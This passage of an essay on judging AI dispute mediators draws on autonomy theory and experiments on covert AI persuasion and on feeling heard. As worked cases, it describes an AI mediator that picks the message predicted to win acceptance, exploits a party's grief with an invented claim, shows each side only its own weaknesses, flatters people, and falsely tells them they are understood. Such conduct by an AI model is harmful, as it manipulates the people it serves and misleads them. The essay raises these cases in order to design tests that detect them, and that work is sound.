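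Both accounts rely on the word "identify", which is ambiguous. If it only means acknowledging that a desire is part of you, an addict can identify with a craving he hates. If it means approving of the desire, people fail to identify with much that is plainly theirs, such as Colin's stubbornness, which he admits and regrets. Dworkin later dropped the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he came to think it was enough that people can change their preferences in light of uncompelled reflection.

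### Why the history of a view matters

On Frankfurt's account, whether a person is autonomous depends only on their present desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes the objection that a hypnotist could implant a second-order desire along with the first-order one. The victim would then be glad to have the implanted first-order desire, and would count as autonomous.

A mediator could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose Colin has come to care more about peace with Ruth than about the top of the sycamore, and is glad of it. Perhaps he thought about it for a week and remembered that his wife and Ruth used to swap seedlings over the fence. Or perhaps the mediator read in his account that his wife planted the tree, drafted twelve messages, predicted how likely each was to make him accept, and chose the one telling him that she would have hated this quarrel,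 though it had no information about how she would have felt.

Colin has the same desire in both cases and is equally glad of it, so Frankfurt would have to judge the cases alike. The cases differ only in how he got the desire.

John Christman proposed in 1991 that this history matters. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions. People are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and their reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Colin would probably have resisted if he had seen the twelve messages with a predicted success rate beside each, so his new desire probably fails these conditions.

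But people can resist a process and still accept its result. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) includes the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods of the crotchety old teacher who taught them. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* therefore revises the condition to concern a person's attitude to the desire in view of its history, rather than their attitude to the history itself. The person also no longer has to approve of the desire, only not to feel deeply alienated from it, which would mean wanting to repudiate it and resist its effects. In Christman's example, a revolutionary discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. Someone else may think their upbringing was too strict and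 still accept how they turned out.

Under the revised condition, Colin might say, "That was a dirty trick, but she would have hated us fighting, and I'm glad I stopped." His wish for peace would then be his own, but the mediator would still have exploited his grief. A person's acceptance of a change can therefore show that the new view is their own without showing that the mediator behaved well.

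Christman adds that autonomous people must be able to change whatever they feel alienated from. In the tree dispute, if Colin learns about the twelve messages after the tree surgeon has cut the tree, he can reject his reasons for agreeing but can't get the two metres back.

### A disclosure test

Christman's condition is hypothetical, since it concerns how a person would react to learning the history of a view. Christman concedes that such conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents could affect the imagined reaction. But an AI mediator can keep a complete record of what it did, so researchers can show people the actual history and see how they react. A test could work like this:

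1. Choose disputes in which the parties can still withdraw, and which are not part of a follow-up study of whether views last, because the disclosure would affect the later answers.
2. Show each party their own answers from before the mediation and everything the mediator sent them.
3. Show them what the mediator told the other side, which drafts it discarded and what its training rewarded.
4. Ask whether they still hold their new view and still accept the agreement. Ask separately whether they approve of what the mediator did.
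5. Give other parties, chosen at random, an equally long account of something harmless, such as how the app stores data, and ask them the same questions.

Each part of the disclosure can reveal something different. If the mediator told each neighbour only about the weaknesses of their own case, Ruth's messages would look honest until she saw Colin's. The discarded drafts could reveal an anchor. If the mediator drafted opening proposals of £400 and £240 and sent the lower one because it predicted a quicker settlement, Ruth can't discover this from the draft she received. Information about the mediator's training reveals little about any particular dispute, but it helps the parties know what to look for. If they learn that the developer rewarded the mediator for acceptances, they will read its compliments differently.

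Researchers need to ask about the view and the agreement separately because people can give up one and keep the other. Colin may decide that £300 was never fair but stick to the agreement because he dreads starting again. His answer about the agreement would then reflect that dread more than the quality of the mediation. A researcher could reduce this problem by asking whether he would accept the same terms today if he could restart the mediation without any trouble or expense.

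### What confidentiality prevents

In a real dispute, the parties often can't see the full record. Ruth told the mediator privately that she hopes to sell her house in spring. If the mediator then wrote to her, "Since you want this settled before you sell", Colin couldn't read that message without learning her secret, which the Model Standards forbid the mediator to reveal without her consent. Discarded drafts can also reveal secrets, since a draft in which Colin pays £500 suggests that he told the mediator he could go that high. Only the information about training doesn't have this problem, and a developer could publish it.

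Asking for consent solves only part of the problem. If the parties agree at the start that each will see everything, they will tell the mediator less, and the test will measure a different kind of mediation. If they consent afterwards, message by message, Ruth may withhold the lines Colin would most object to.

An independent reader, bound to secrecy, could help by reading both sets of messages and answering a few fixed questions for each party. Did the mediator give the two of you conflicting accounts of the facts? Did it tell you only about the weaknesses of your own case? Did it hold back a proposal you might have preferred? This protects the parties' secrets, but Ruth has to trust the reader's judgement about what would matter to her.

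Disclosure can also do harm when no secrets are involved. The mediator rewrote Ruth's "selfish old man" as a sentence about vegetables, and if Colin reads the original, he may abandon an agreement that was serving them both. Christman describes similar harm from reflection within a couple. One of them announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering whether the relationship is worth it, and her partner is shaken even if she has concluded that it is.

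For these reasons, it makes sense to develop the test on staged disputes, where researchers can invent the secrets and reveal everything afterwards. The drawback is that someone playing Colin hasn't lost a wife, so they may forgive a message about her too easily.

### What happens when people learn that an AI was biased

The closest evidence comes from AI writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence as someone types. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third, chosen at random, wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

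In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people about as far the other way. The effects were small (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and few people noticed the cause. Only 10% of those whose opinion the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. Only about 20% of those it contradicted said that it had influenced their argument.

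*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose AI assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of its suggestions moved toward its position. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less than those of people who saw the suggestions, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

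In the second experiment, 1,097 people whose opinions had been recorded weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with a biased assistant again shifted toward its side, while those of people without one did not change. The researchers told some people that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift; "nothing helped", says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. In Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, Naaman calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations", which fits the view that covertness is a sign of manipulation.

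The people who heard about the bias afterwards kept their view, but this doesn't show that they passed the disclosure test. The researchers asked what they thought about the issue, not whether they accepted how they had come to think it. Most of the participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them. Someone who learns that a tool was biased but believes it had no effect on them will see no reason to reconsider their view. Someone who does suspect an effect can't tell how far to move back towards their earlier view.

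A disclosure therefore needs to describe the person as well as the machine. Ruth should see that she answered "six" before the mediation and "two" after it, and how much similar people's answers changed without a mediator. She may not remember her first answer, and may sincerely believe that she never wanted more than two metres off. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people at the end of the study what they had thought before it began, their recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used.

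Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic issue on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT persuaded participants less if they had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples as healthy or diseased, first with the help of an AI that made systematic errors and then alone. A warning about the risk of error made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

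These tasks may explain the difference. ChatGPT was openly arguing for a position, so people knew what to resist, and the tissue samples had correct answers that people could check. Users of a writing assistant have no comparable chance to resist or check its influence, because its suggestions arrive in the middle of their own sentences. Ruth would be in the same position if an app offered her wording for her account of the dispute.

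None of these experiments concerns mediation. Only Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people about the bias after the AI had influenced them, as a disclosure test would. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether the parties to a dispute change their answers after learning what an AI mediator told the other side, or what the mediator was rewarded for in training.

### Can people judge what changed them?

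One reason to doubt people's answers, even after full disclosure, is that the mediator may have influenced the standards they judge by as well as the view they are judging. Suppose it has praised Ruth for weeks for being reasonable, so she now thinks any complaint about the process is petty. She reads the record, sees the flattery and says it doesn't bother her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several philosophers who have made this objection about oppression, which can distort people's reflection on their choices as much as the choices themselves.

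Christman replies by excluding reflection under distorting influences, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that left no room for questions. That is reasonable as a definition but hard to apply, because mild flattery is not on the list and Ruth can't tell how much it has affected her. A researcher can do better by asking about standards in advance. Before the mediation, Ruth could say whether she would accept certain practices, such as the mediator telling her only about the weak points of her case. If she objects then but not afterward, something has changed her standards. People who have had no contact with the mediator could also read the record and say whether they would accept such treatment. Neither comparison is decisive, since Ruth might have relaxed her standards for a good reason, but a large gap would call for an explanation.

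People also invent reasons for views they never chose, as the Swedish participants did when they had to explain a false record of their own answers. Ruth may be doing the same if she says after the disclosure, "I'd have come round to two metres anyway". Christman accepts that people are often wrong about their own motives, and cites evidence that they credit themselves with their successes, blame circumstances for their failures and find fault with unflattering evidence. But Christman distinguishes epistemic authority, which people have if they are in the best position to know the truth about themselves, from the authority to speak for themselves, which they can have because nobody else may commit them to a value. Christman thinks that political debate needs only the second, and that people keep it even when they misunderstand their own motives.

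The same division suits the disclosure test. A randomised experiment can identify what caused Ruth's change of mind better than she can, so she only has to say whether she accepts the change once she knows the cause. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who has just defended a view may go on defending it out of pride. Researchers could avoid encouraging this by not asking Ruth to justify her new view before she has seen the record.

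Another worry is that reflection has no natural end. If Ruth's wish to settle counts as her own only because she endorses it, we can ask whether the endorsement is her own, and so on indefinitely. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop at a decisive commitment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as one a person makes without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate about further. He later appealed to satisfaction instead, meaning that a person feels no restlessness or resistance toward a motive. Critics find the stopping point arbitrary, and a person may feel no restlessness simply because they don't know something that would trouble them.

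In practice, the test can stop when more information no longer changes people's answers. If Ruth gives the same answer after seeing Colin's messages and again after seeing the discarded drafts, a third round would probably add little. But disclosure also influences people, and if the mediator writes it, the parties are relying on the system under review to describe its own conduct. A mediator that won acceptance by soothing people could soothe them again in its explanation. The parties should therefore see the original messages and drafts, and somebody else should write any explanation.

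Finally, people may reject a sound change because they dislike AI, so a harsh disclosure could make any mediator fail this test. Colin may learn from the mediator, correctly, that a light cut won't harm the sycamore, then stop believing it when he finds out that software drafted the message and rejected eleven others. The ChatGPT experiment suggests that this risk is real. People who thought the model was biased were harder to persuade, even though the researchers had told it to stay truthful and it was arguing for what most economists believe.

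The remedy is to run the test on an honest mediator as well as a misleading one. For example, researchers could build one mediator that gives balanced assessments and another that tells each party only about the weaknesses in their own case. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who still accept their agreement.

| | After a harmless account | After full disclosure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
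| Balanced mediator | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Misleading mediator | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

The 10-point fall for the balanced mediator measures how much people dislike AI, or dislike seeing how any mediation works. The additional 25 points for the misleading one are due to what it did. Before the disclosure, the two mediators looked equally successful. If the two falls had been the same size, the test would have failed to detect a mediator that the researchers knew was misleading, and its results for other mediators would be worthless. Equal falls are a serious possibility, because debriefing failed in the experiments on writing assistants.

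Colin is still entitled to refuse a mediator because it is a machine, even if it has told him only the truth. That is an objection to using the app at all, so he should be asked about it before the mediation begins.

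## The sense of being understood

Colin could accept everything the mediator did to get him to agree to £300 and still believe that Ruth has no idea why he cares about the tree. People in a quarrel often want the other side to see their point, even if the other side concedes nothing. Some researchers therefore judge a conversation by whether the people in it felt understood.

"Being understood" can mean three things. Colin feels heard by the mediator if he thinks the app listened to him and grasped what he said. He feels understood by the other party if he believes that Ruth knows what the tree means to him. And Ruth understands him accurately if she could correctly say what he wants and why, whether or not he thinks she understands him.

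A person's sense of being understood can easily be wrong. Ruth may know that Colin's late wife planted the sycamore, while Colin, who no longer speaks to Ruth, assumes she has forgotten. Or the AI mediator may assure him that Ruth appreciates how much the tree matters, when she thinks he is just being stubborn. Since they type only to the mediator, most of what Colin believes about Ruth's understanding comes from it.

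### Two published scales

In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg wrote 16 statements to measure whether people feel heard. They tested them on 194 Dutch people, who each recalled an online conversation in which they had or had not felt heard. The researchers kept eight statements. One is "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)", and the rest cover five components of feeling heard. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

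| Component | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Voice | "I could say what I really wanted to say" |
| Attention | "the other listened to what I said" |
| Empathy | "the other tried to put him/herself in my shoes" |
| Respect | "the other treated me with respect" |
| Common ground | "we understood each other" |

People who gave a high rating on one component generally did so on the others, so the scale produces a single score.

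Roos and colleagues dropped the statement "we looked at things differently" because answers to it were only weakly related to answers to the other statements. This is some evidence that people can feel heard by someone who disagrees with them. But when they asked people why they had or hadn't felt heard, some mentioned agreement, and one reasoned that if two people reach a decision together, the other person must have listened. A settlement by itself could therefore raise the score.

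When the mediator is an AI, the scale also needs to define who "the other" is. In the charity experiments, the researchers, who wrote of an "illusion of inclusion", asked people whether they "felt heard and understood" but not by whom, so someone could have been rating the facilitator, the group or both.

In *‘They just don’t understand us’*, Livingstone, Fernández Rodríguez and Rothers (2019) measured felt understanding between groups, which they define as the belief that another group understands and accepts one's own group's perspectives. Accepting a perspective, in their sense, means recognising that people sincerely hold it and that it matters to them, which is possible without agreeing. People rate 15 statements from −3 to 3. In the version for Scotland, they said whether the English have "a very good understanding of the views" of Scottish people, or "have little idea about" Scottish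 culture. In a version for the tree dispute, Ruth might say whether Colin understands why she wants more light.

Livingstone and colleagues surveyed 5,033 people in Scotland and found that feeling understood by the English predicted trust in the UK's institutions and opposition to independence better than the other beliefs they measured, such as whether the English are likeable or competent. The survey can't show whether the feeling or the political views came first. Someone who already wants independence has a reason to say that the English don't understand Scotland.

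### A measure that does not reward conversion

The main argument for these scales is that a mediator can raise the scores without changing anyone's position. If Ruth still wants six metres off the tree and Colin still wants none, but each now feels that the other sees the problem from their side, their scores will rise even though a measure of convergence would count the mediation as a failure. A developer who trained a mediator to raise these scores would have less reason to wear Colin down.

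In a critique of the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that measures of agreement leave out this side of deliberation. He objects that the researchers did not measure mutual respect, trust or empathy, or whether participants' attitudes toward each other changed. Without such measurements, he argues, it is hard to tell whether the machine fostered real engagement or merely "the illusion of consensus". Participants often said that they had learned about other people's views, which answers a small part of the objection. The rest is fair, and a few more survey questions would have helped to address it.

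Sætra also thinks respect and acknowledgement require people to deal with each other directly. An AI can assist with that too, by helping people word what they say to each other.

### Arguing about gun laws with an AI assistant

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested such an assistant in October 2022 on 1,574 people in the United States. They paired people who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. In some pairs, chosen at random, one partner had help from GPT-3, an early large language model. It stepped in at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that, before the message went out, and offered three rewordings:

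- A restatement repeated the partner's main point, to show that the writer had understood it.
- A validation recognised the partner's right to their opinion without agreeing, as in "I can see you care a lot about this issue".
- A polite version said the same thing more courteously.

The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time.

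Afterwards, people whose partners had used the assistant rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they "felt heard and understood by my partner". They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents on gun policy in general, which Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity. The people who used the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, perhaps because their own partners had no help validating them, but their reciprocity rose by about as much. Neither group changed its views on gun laws any more than people in ordinary chats did.

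The experiment produced the pattern that supporters of the measure hope for, but the effects were small, and Argyle and colleagues found no sign of them when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the planned four suggestions. Among them, partners' reciprocity rose by about 6 points, but that comparison assumes that the assistant did not influence who stayed to the end.

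It is less clear that anyone understood anyone better. The survey covered the conversation, opponents in general and gun laws, but not whether either partner could say what the other thought. Restating a partner's argument requires some grasp of it, but GPT-3 supplied the restatements. "I can see you care a lot about this issue" fits almost anyone with an opinion, and the writer could send it without reading the partner's messages. Messages sent with the assistant's help also contained more expressions of agreement than people's own drafts, although their views on gun laws had not moved any further. Some partners may therefore have thought they agreed more than they did.

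Argyle and colleagues had no group that received only advice on how to word messages, so they couldn't tell whether people needed an AI to write for them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes a later experiment on group discussions that included an advice-only group and compared two AI assistants. One received only the user's own view, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". The other also took the rest of the group's views into account. Users of either assistant could feel that they had expressed themselves well, but only the second had any information about the people they were addressing.

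Other kinds of help can also improve how people rate a discussion. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Behrendt and colleagues tested a tool in 2025 that recommended other people's comments to users of an online participation platform. Participation increased. Users also rated the quality of the deliberation higher and didn't feel less autonomous, but these ratings, too, reflect how the discussion felt.

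### Feeling understood by people who have done nothing

The clearest evidence that people can feel understood when nobody has understood them comes from experiments with invented news stories. In *Do you get us?*, Livingstone, Windeatt and colleagues (2020) had people read that another group either understood or misunderstood their own, though nobody in the other group had done anything. Young adults, for example, read that the over-50s' understanding of their generation was "highly accurate" or "highly inaccurate".

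In four of the six studies, which concerned gender, feminism, rival universities and Brexit, people who read that the other group understood them had better attitudes toward it, with an average correlation of 0.25. In the two studies where the other group was older people, the effect was reversed, which lowers the average across all six studies to 0.10. The researchers suggest that young adults responded with patronising kindness to a group they saw as warm but not very competent. However, the researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the data.

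Ioku and Watamura (2024), in *An experimental study of the process of felt understanding in intergroup relations*, found a similar effect with 476 Japanese adults, who read an invented article about how well Chinese people understood the Japanese. Those who read the favourable version rated their feelings toward Chinese people at 48 degrees on a 100-degree thermometer, compared with 39 for the others, and also trusted Chinese people more.

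A mediator could do the same to Colin by telling him that Ruth now understands how he feels. A developer who rewards the mediator when people feel understood encourages it to say so whether or not it is true. Colin might then trust Ruth more than he should, and accept a promise about future complaints that she doesn't intend to keep. Flattery is another easy way to make people feel understood.

### The same message under a different label

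*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of a message from the effect of believing an AI or a human wrote it. Participants received a response written by either an AI or an untrained person. Whichever they received, the researchers told some that the author was an AI and others that the author was human, so some people had the wrong information.

People felt more heard by the AI's messages than by human ones, but less heard when they believed a message came from AI. USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects roughly cancelled out. So when the messages were accurately labelled, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also notes.

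The AI may have earned part of its advantage, because it detected people's emotions better than the human writers did. It also offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions. These differences can't explain the effect of the label. People's beliefs about who wrote a message changed how heard they felt, even though the message reflected their situation equally well either way.

Yin describes this as a bias against AI. A more sympathetic interpretation is that people want someone to understand them, not just an accurate message. If so, learning that no person was involved gives them a good reason to feel less heard. Either way, feeling heard depends on more than the accuracy of the message.

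*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study in which an AI wrote every response, but participants found the responses labelled as human more empathetic. The more they suspected that an AI had edited a "human" response, the less empathetic they found it. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI created more closeness than humans did only when it was labelled as human.

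This is a problem for assistants like the one in the gun experiment. If Colin suspects that the app wrote Ruth's kind words, he may discount them. Senior members of the Korean groups similarly ignored objections that an AI relayed, which left the juniors who wrote them feeling marginalised. Developers should therefore tell people in tests that the mediator is an AI. If people thought it was human, it would look better in the test than it will in use.

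### When an AI misjudges people who feel understood

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares users' feeling of being understood with the system's errors. The system is an AI companion for emotional support, not a mediator, but few studies make this comparison so directly. Nineteen adults in the United States used it for 14 days, for a total of 1,093 sessions.

In each session, a participant described something that had happened. The system estimated how pleasant the person's feelings were, how intense they were and how much in control the person felt, each on a nine-point scale. Participants rated the same three things without seeing the estimates. They then had a short guided conversation with the system and rated from 1 to 7 how well it had understood them.

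The average rating for understanding was 5.45. The system's estimates of pleasantness correlated fairly well with people's own ratings (0.68), but its estimates of intensity correlated poorly (0.24). If people felt understood because the system had read their feelings correctly, larger errors should have gone with lower ratings of understanding, but they hardly did. For pleasantness, the 95% interval for the correlation between error and felt understanding ran from about −0.17 to 0.15, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The intervals for intensity and control also included zero.

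This finding has several limitations. Participants never saw the estimates, so they were judging the conversation, which could have shown insight even when the estimates were wrong. Most of the ratings were high, which leaves little variation for accuracy to explain. A rating of 4 or less led to a request for a correction, so someone in a hurry had a reason to choose 5. Mood is also only part of what there is to understand about a person.

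Participants' explanations are more useful for mediation. Fourteen of the 19 valued the system's clarifying and follow-up questions, and people said they felt understood when it acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. A mediator should do these things anyway, but it could ask Colin three thoughtful questions, acknowledge his grief and still misstate his reasons in its summary.

The feeling isn't always so easy to produce. *Feeling Heard*, a different paper from the similarly titled one by Roos and colleagues, collected people's stories about being listened to at work. Attentive behaviour alone was usually not enough. People felt heard when the listener also made a reasonable attempt to meet their needs, sometimes over weeks. The researchers call it "superficial listening" when someone pays attention but doesn't follow through. A researcher could therefore ask Colin the same questions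 again after he has read the final terms, when he can see what the mediator did with what he told it.

### Checking the feeling against the facts

Asking people how well they understand each other doesn't show whether they do. Bergen and Kraus, for instance, asked students how prepared they felt to understand the other side, which measures their confidence rather than their understanding. A better method copies ordinary conversation. As Roos and colleagues explain, one person says something, the listener shows how they have understood it, and the first person confirms or corrects this. Communication researchers call this grounding. A mediation can include it twice, once between each party and the mediator, and once between the parties.

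Each party checks the mediator by reading its summary of their view and correcting any mistakes. A researcher can count the important corrections and see whether each one survives in later drafts. The count alone can be misleading, because people stop correcting a system that doesn't learn. Nine participants in the study by Quan and colleagues said that their corrections did not last or that they eventually gave up making them. Ruth also gave up when "open to compromise" came back in the second version of her summary. A lack of corrections is good evidence only if the earlier corrections are still in the summary.

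Each party can test their understanding of the other's view by restating it until the other person accepts the restatement. Ruth might begin with "Colin is too mean to pay for the damage", which he would reject. She might then try "Colin thinks a leaking drain cracked the path, so he doesn't see why he should pay". If he accepts this, she has understood him accurately on that point, though she may still think he is wrong about the drain. His acceptance also gives him better grounds for feeling understood than the mediator's assurance would.

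*PerspectiveCoach* (2026) reports a small trial of this kind, in which four pairs of people restated each other's concerns and could ask for revisions. Four people asked for changes, and three of them had low scores on at least two of three measures of how closely the restatement matched the original concern. This suggests that people's objections reflect real faults in a restatement, though a sample of eight is too small to establish much.

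The parties need to write the restatements themselves. With an assistant like the one in the gun experiment, Ruth could send Colin an accurate account of his view without having read it closely. Even without an assistant, she could copy his words back to him. A mediator can guard against this by asking Ruth to predict Colin's answer to a question he hasn't yet addressed, such as whether he would object less to a cut in the autumn than in the spring, and comparing her prediction with his answer.

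Acceptance is an imperfect sign that someone feels understood. Colin may accept a poor restatement because he is tired, just as he might accept poor terms, or he may reject every version that doesn't say he is right. It makes sense to limit the number of attempts and record his remaining objections, because a mediator that rewarded acceptance above all else would recreate the problem with counting agreements.

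A quiz can test whether someone understands a viewpoint without relying on the approval of the person who holds it. In *How Different, or Different How?* (2026), 63 people talked with a system that presented other viewpoints on whether to allow hunting. They then tried to reconstruct one of these viewpoints by marking it as for, against or neutral on each of five concepts. The researchers scored how much better the answers fitted that viewpoint than the others, and adjusted for the score expected from someone who knew nothing about it.

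Neighbours would need a similar adjustment, because a crude stereotype of an angry neighbour gets some answers right. Suppose Ruth privately answers ten questions about what she wants, and Colin later guesses her answers. If he gets a share *A* of them right, and a stranger who knows only the outline of the dispute gets a share *G*, his score could be

$$U = \frac{A - G}{1 - G}$$

A score of 0 means Colin knows no more about her than the stranger does, and 1 means he got everything right. If the stranger gets four answers right and Colin gets seven, he scores 0.5. He should also take the quiz before the mediation, since he has lived next door to her and may already know a lot about her. In political discussions, surveys can supply the right answers to questions about what the other side believes. Lira Luttges and colleagues claim that conversations with a chatbot that plays a political opponent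 correct misperceptions about the other side, among other benefits.

Invented results for two mediators show why both kinds of measure are needed:

| | Feels understood by the other party (1 to 7) | Other party's quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Before mediation | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| After a soothing mediator | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| After a mediator that uses restatement | 5.1 | 0.6 |

A developer who judged mediators only by whether users felt understood would choose the soothing one, even though its users understand each other no better than when they started.

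The questions and restatements can cover only what each party is willing to share, so Colin's score shouldn't depend on whether he knows that Ruth hopes to sell her house.

Accurate understanding can also make people like each other less. If a mediator softens Ruth's insults, scores will probably be higher on the questionnaire and lower on a quiz about her opinion of Colin.

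## Comparing outcomes with the parties' goals and with other processes

Ruth and Colin could both feel understood and still agree to terms that give them little of what they wanted. Researchers therefore also need comparisons that don't rely on what people think of the mediation. They can score a settlement against the priorities the parties stated beforehand, or track who changed position and in which direction. They can also check whether people move in the same direction when they deliberate without AI, and give similar groups different mediators to see whether the agreements differ.

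### Scoring a settlement against stated priorities

Hale and Gratch asked people to divide 100 points among the issues in a dispute before it began, according to how much each issue mattered to them. Afterwards, they scored the outcome for each party *a* as

$$U_a = \sum_i w_{i,a}\,\ell_{i,a}$$

Here $w_{i,a}$ is the number of points the party gave to issue *i*, and $\ell_{i,a}$ is how well they did on it, from 0 (the worst result for them) to 1 (the best).

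A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one, and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate over the refund, the reviews and apologies.

The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund, 16 to having the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 to receiving an apology. On average, sellers gave 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to having the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping their own up and 15 to receiving an apology. The table shows how three possible deals score on these figures. Both sides apologise in all three, and neither loses points by doing so.

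| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, only the seller's review comes down | 71.5 | 34.5 | 106 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review comes down | 70 | 61 | 131 |
| Full refund, both reviews come down | 86 | 45 | 131 |

If the parties replace the partial refund with a full one in return for removing the buyer's review, and the seller's review stays up, the buyer loses 1.5 points and the seller gains 26.5. Negotiation researchers call such improvements joint gains, and they are possible because the two sides care about different things. A mediator that only asked both sides to meet in the middle on the refund would miss this improvement.

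The total doesn't show who benefits. The two deals with a full refund both score 131, the highest total possible here, but the seller gets 61 points from one and 45 from the other. A mediator that consistently favoured buyers could therefore still achieve the maximum joint gains every time.

The points also can't be compared directly between people. Everyone has 100 to give out, so a mildly annoyed seller counts for as much as a desperate buyer. People who aim low can score well. A seller who put all 100 points on keeping their own review up would score 100 for a very poor deal, as long as the review stayed up.

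### The refund dispute with an AI mediator, a human one or none

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 Americans to play the seller. Some had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had a human mediator without professional training, recruited from the same platform, and the rest had none. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' priorities. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away.

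| Mediator | Settled | Walked away | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

The differences between the groups are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.53), so they don't support ranking the AI first and human mediators below no mediator. If four more disputes with an AI mediator had ended in impasse, the AI's impasse rate would have matched the rate without a mediator. The 95% interval for the difference between AI and human mediators runs from about 30 points in the AI's favour to 8 points in the humans' favour, so the experiment does not establish whether AI mediators help people settle.

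Fewer impasses may also not be better for the sellers. Hale and Gratch scored every walk-away as zero for both sides, which matches how they paid people, since nobody who walked away got a bonus. In the story, though, a seller who walks away keeps the money and leaves their own review up. By the average seller's priorities, that is worth 55 points, more than the seller would get from each of two of the three deals in the table. A mediator that talked the seller into either of those two deals would have raised the settlement rate but left the seller worse off, unless the buyer had some other way to get the money back.

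Colin is in a similar position, because he keeps his whole tree and pays nothing if the talks fail. A fairer score would subtract what each party would have had without a deal. Colin's two metres and £300 would then count as losses. He should also assign points to ending the quarrel, so that its value to him can be weighed against those losses.

The evidence that the AI mediators beat the human ones at finding joint gains, when a dispute left a lot of room for them, is thin. Hale and Gratch measured the room for joint gains, which they call integrative potential, by comparing the two sides' lists of points:

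$$IP = 1 - \frac{X_b \cdot X_s}{\lVert X_b\rVert\,\lVert X_s\rVert}$$

$X_b$ and $X_s$ are the buyer's and seller's points for each issue. The fraction, known as cosine similarity, is 1 if both sides spread their points in the same proportions and 0 if they care about entirely different issues. With this buyer, the integrative potential is only about 0.08 for a seller with average priorities, compared with 0.77 for a seller who cares only about the buyer's review.

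The AI's advantage over human mediators in total points grew as integrative potential rose, though this trend was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056). The p-value was 0.04 for sellers' points alone and 0.16 for buyers' points. The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show whether either kind of mediator was better than none.

Scoring walkaways as zero causes a problem here as well, because the average then depends on both how good the deals were and how many there were. Suppose every settlement under both kinds of mediator had been worth 120 points. With the settlement rates in the table, disputes mediated by the AI would have averaged 63 points and those mediated by humans 50, although the deals were equally good. The AI may have helped people find better trades, or people may have settled more often when there was a good trade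 to find. Comparing only the settled disputes would help, although the disputes that settle under one mediator may be easier than those that settle under another.

The AI's clearest success was calming people down. Another language model rated the share of negative emotion in sellers' messages at 0.24 before the AI's interventions and 0.18 after them. Human mediators had no significant effect. Calming a seller is useful if anger is preventing a good deal, but anger may also stop the seller from accepting a bad one.

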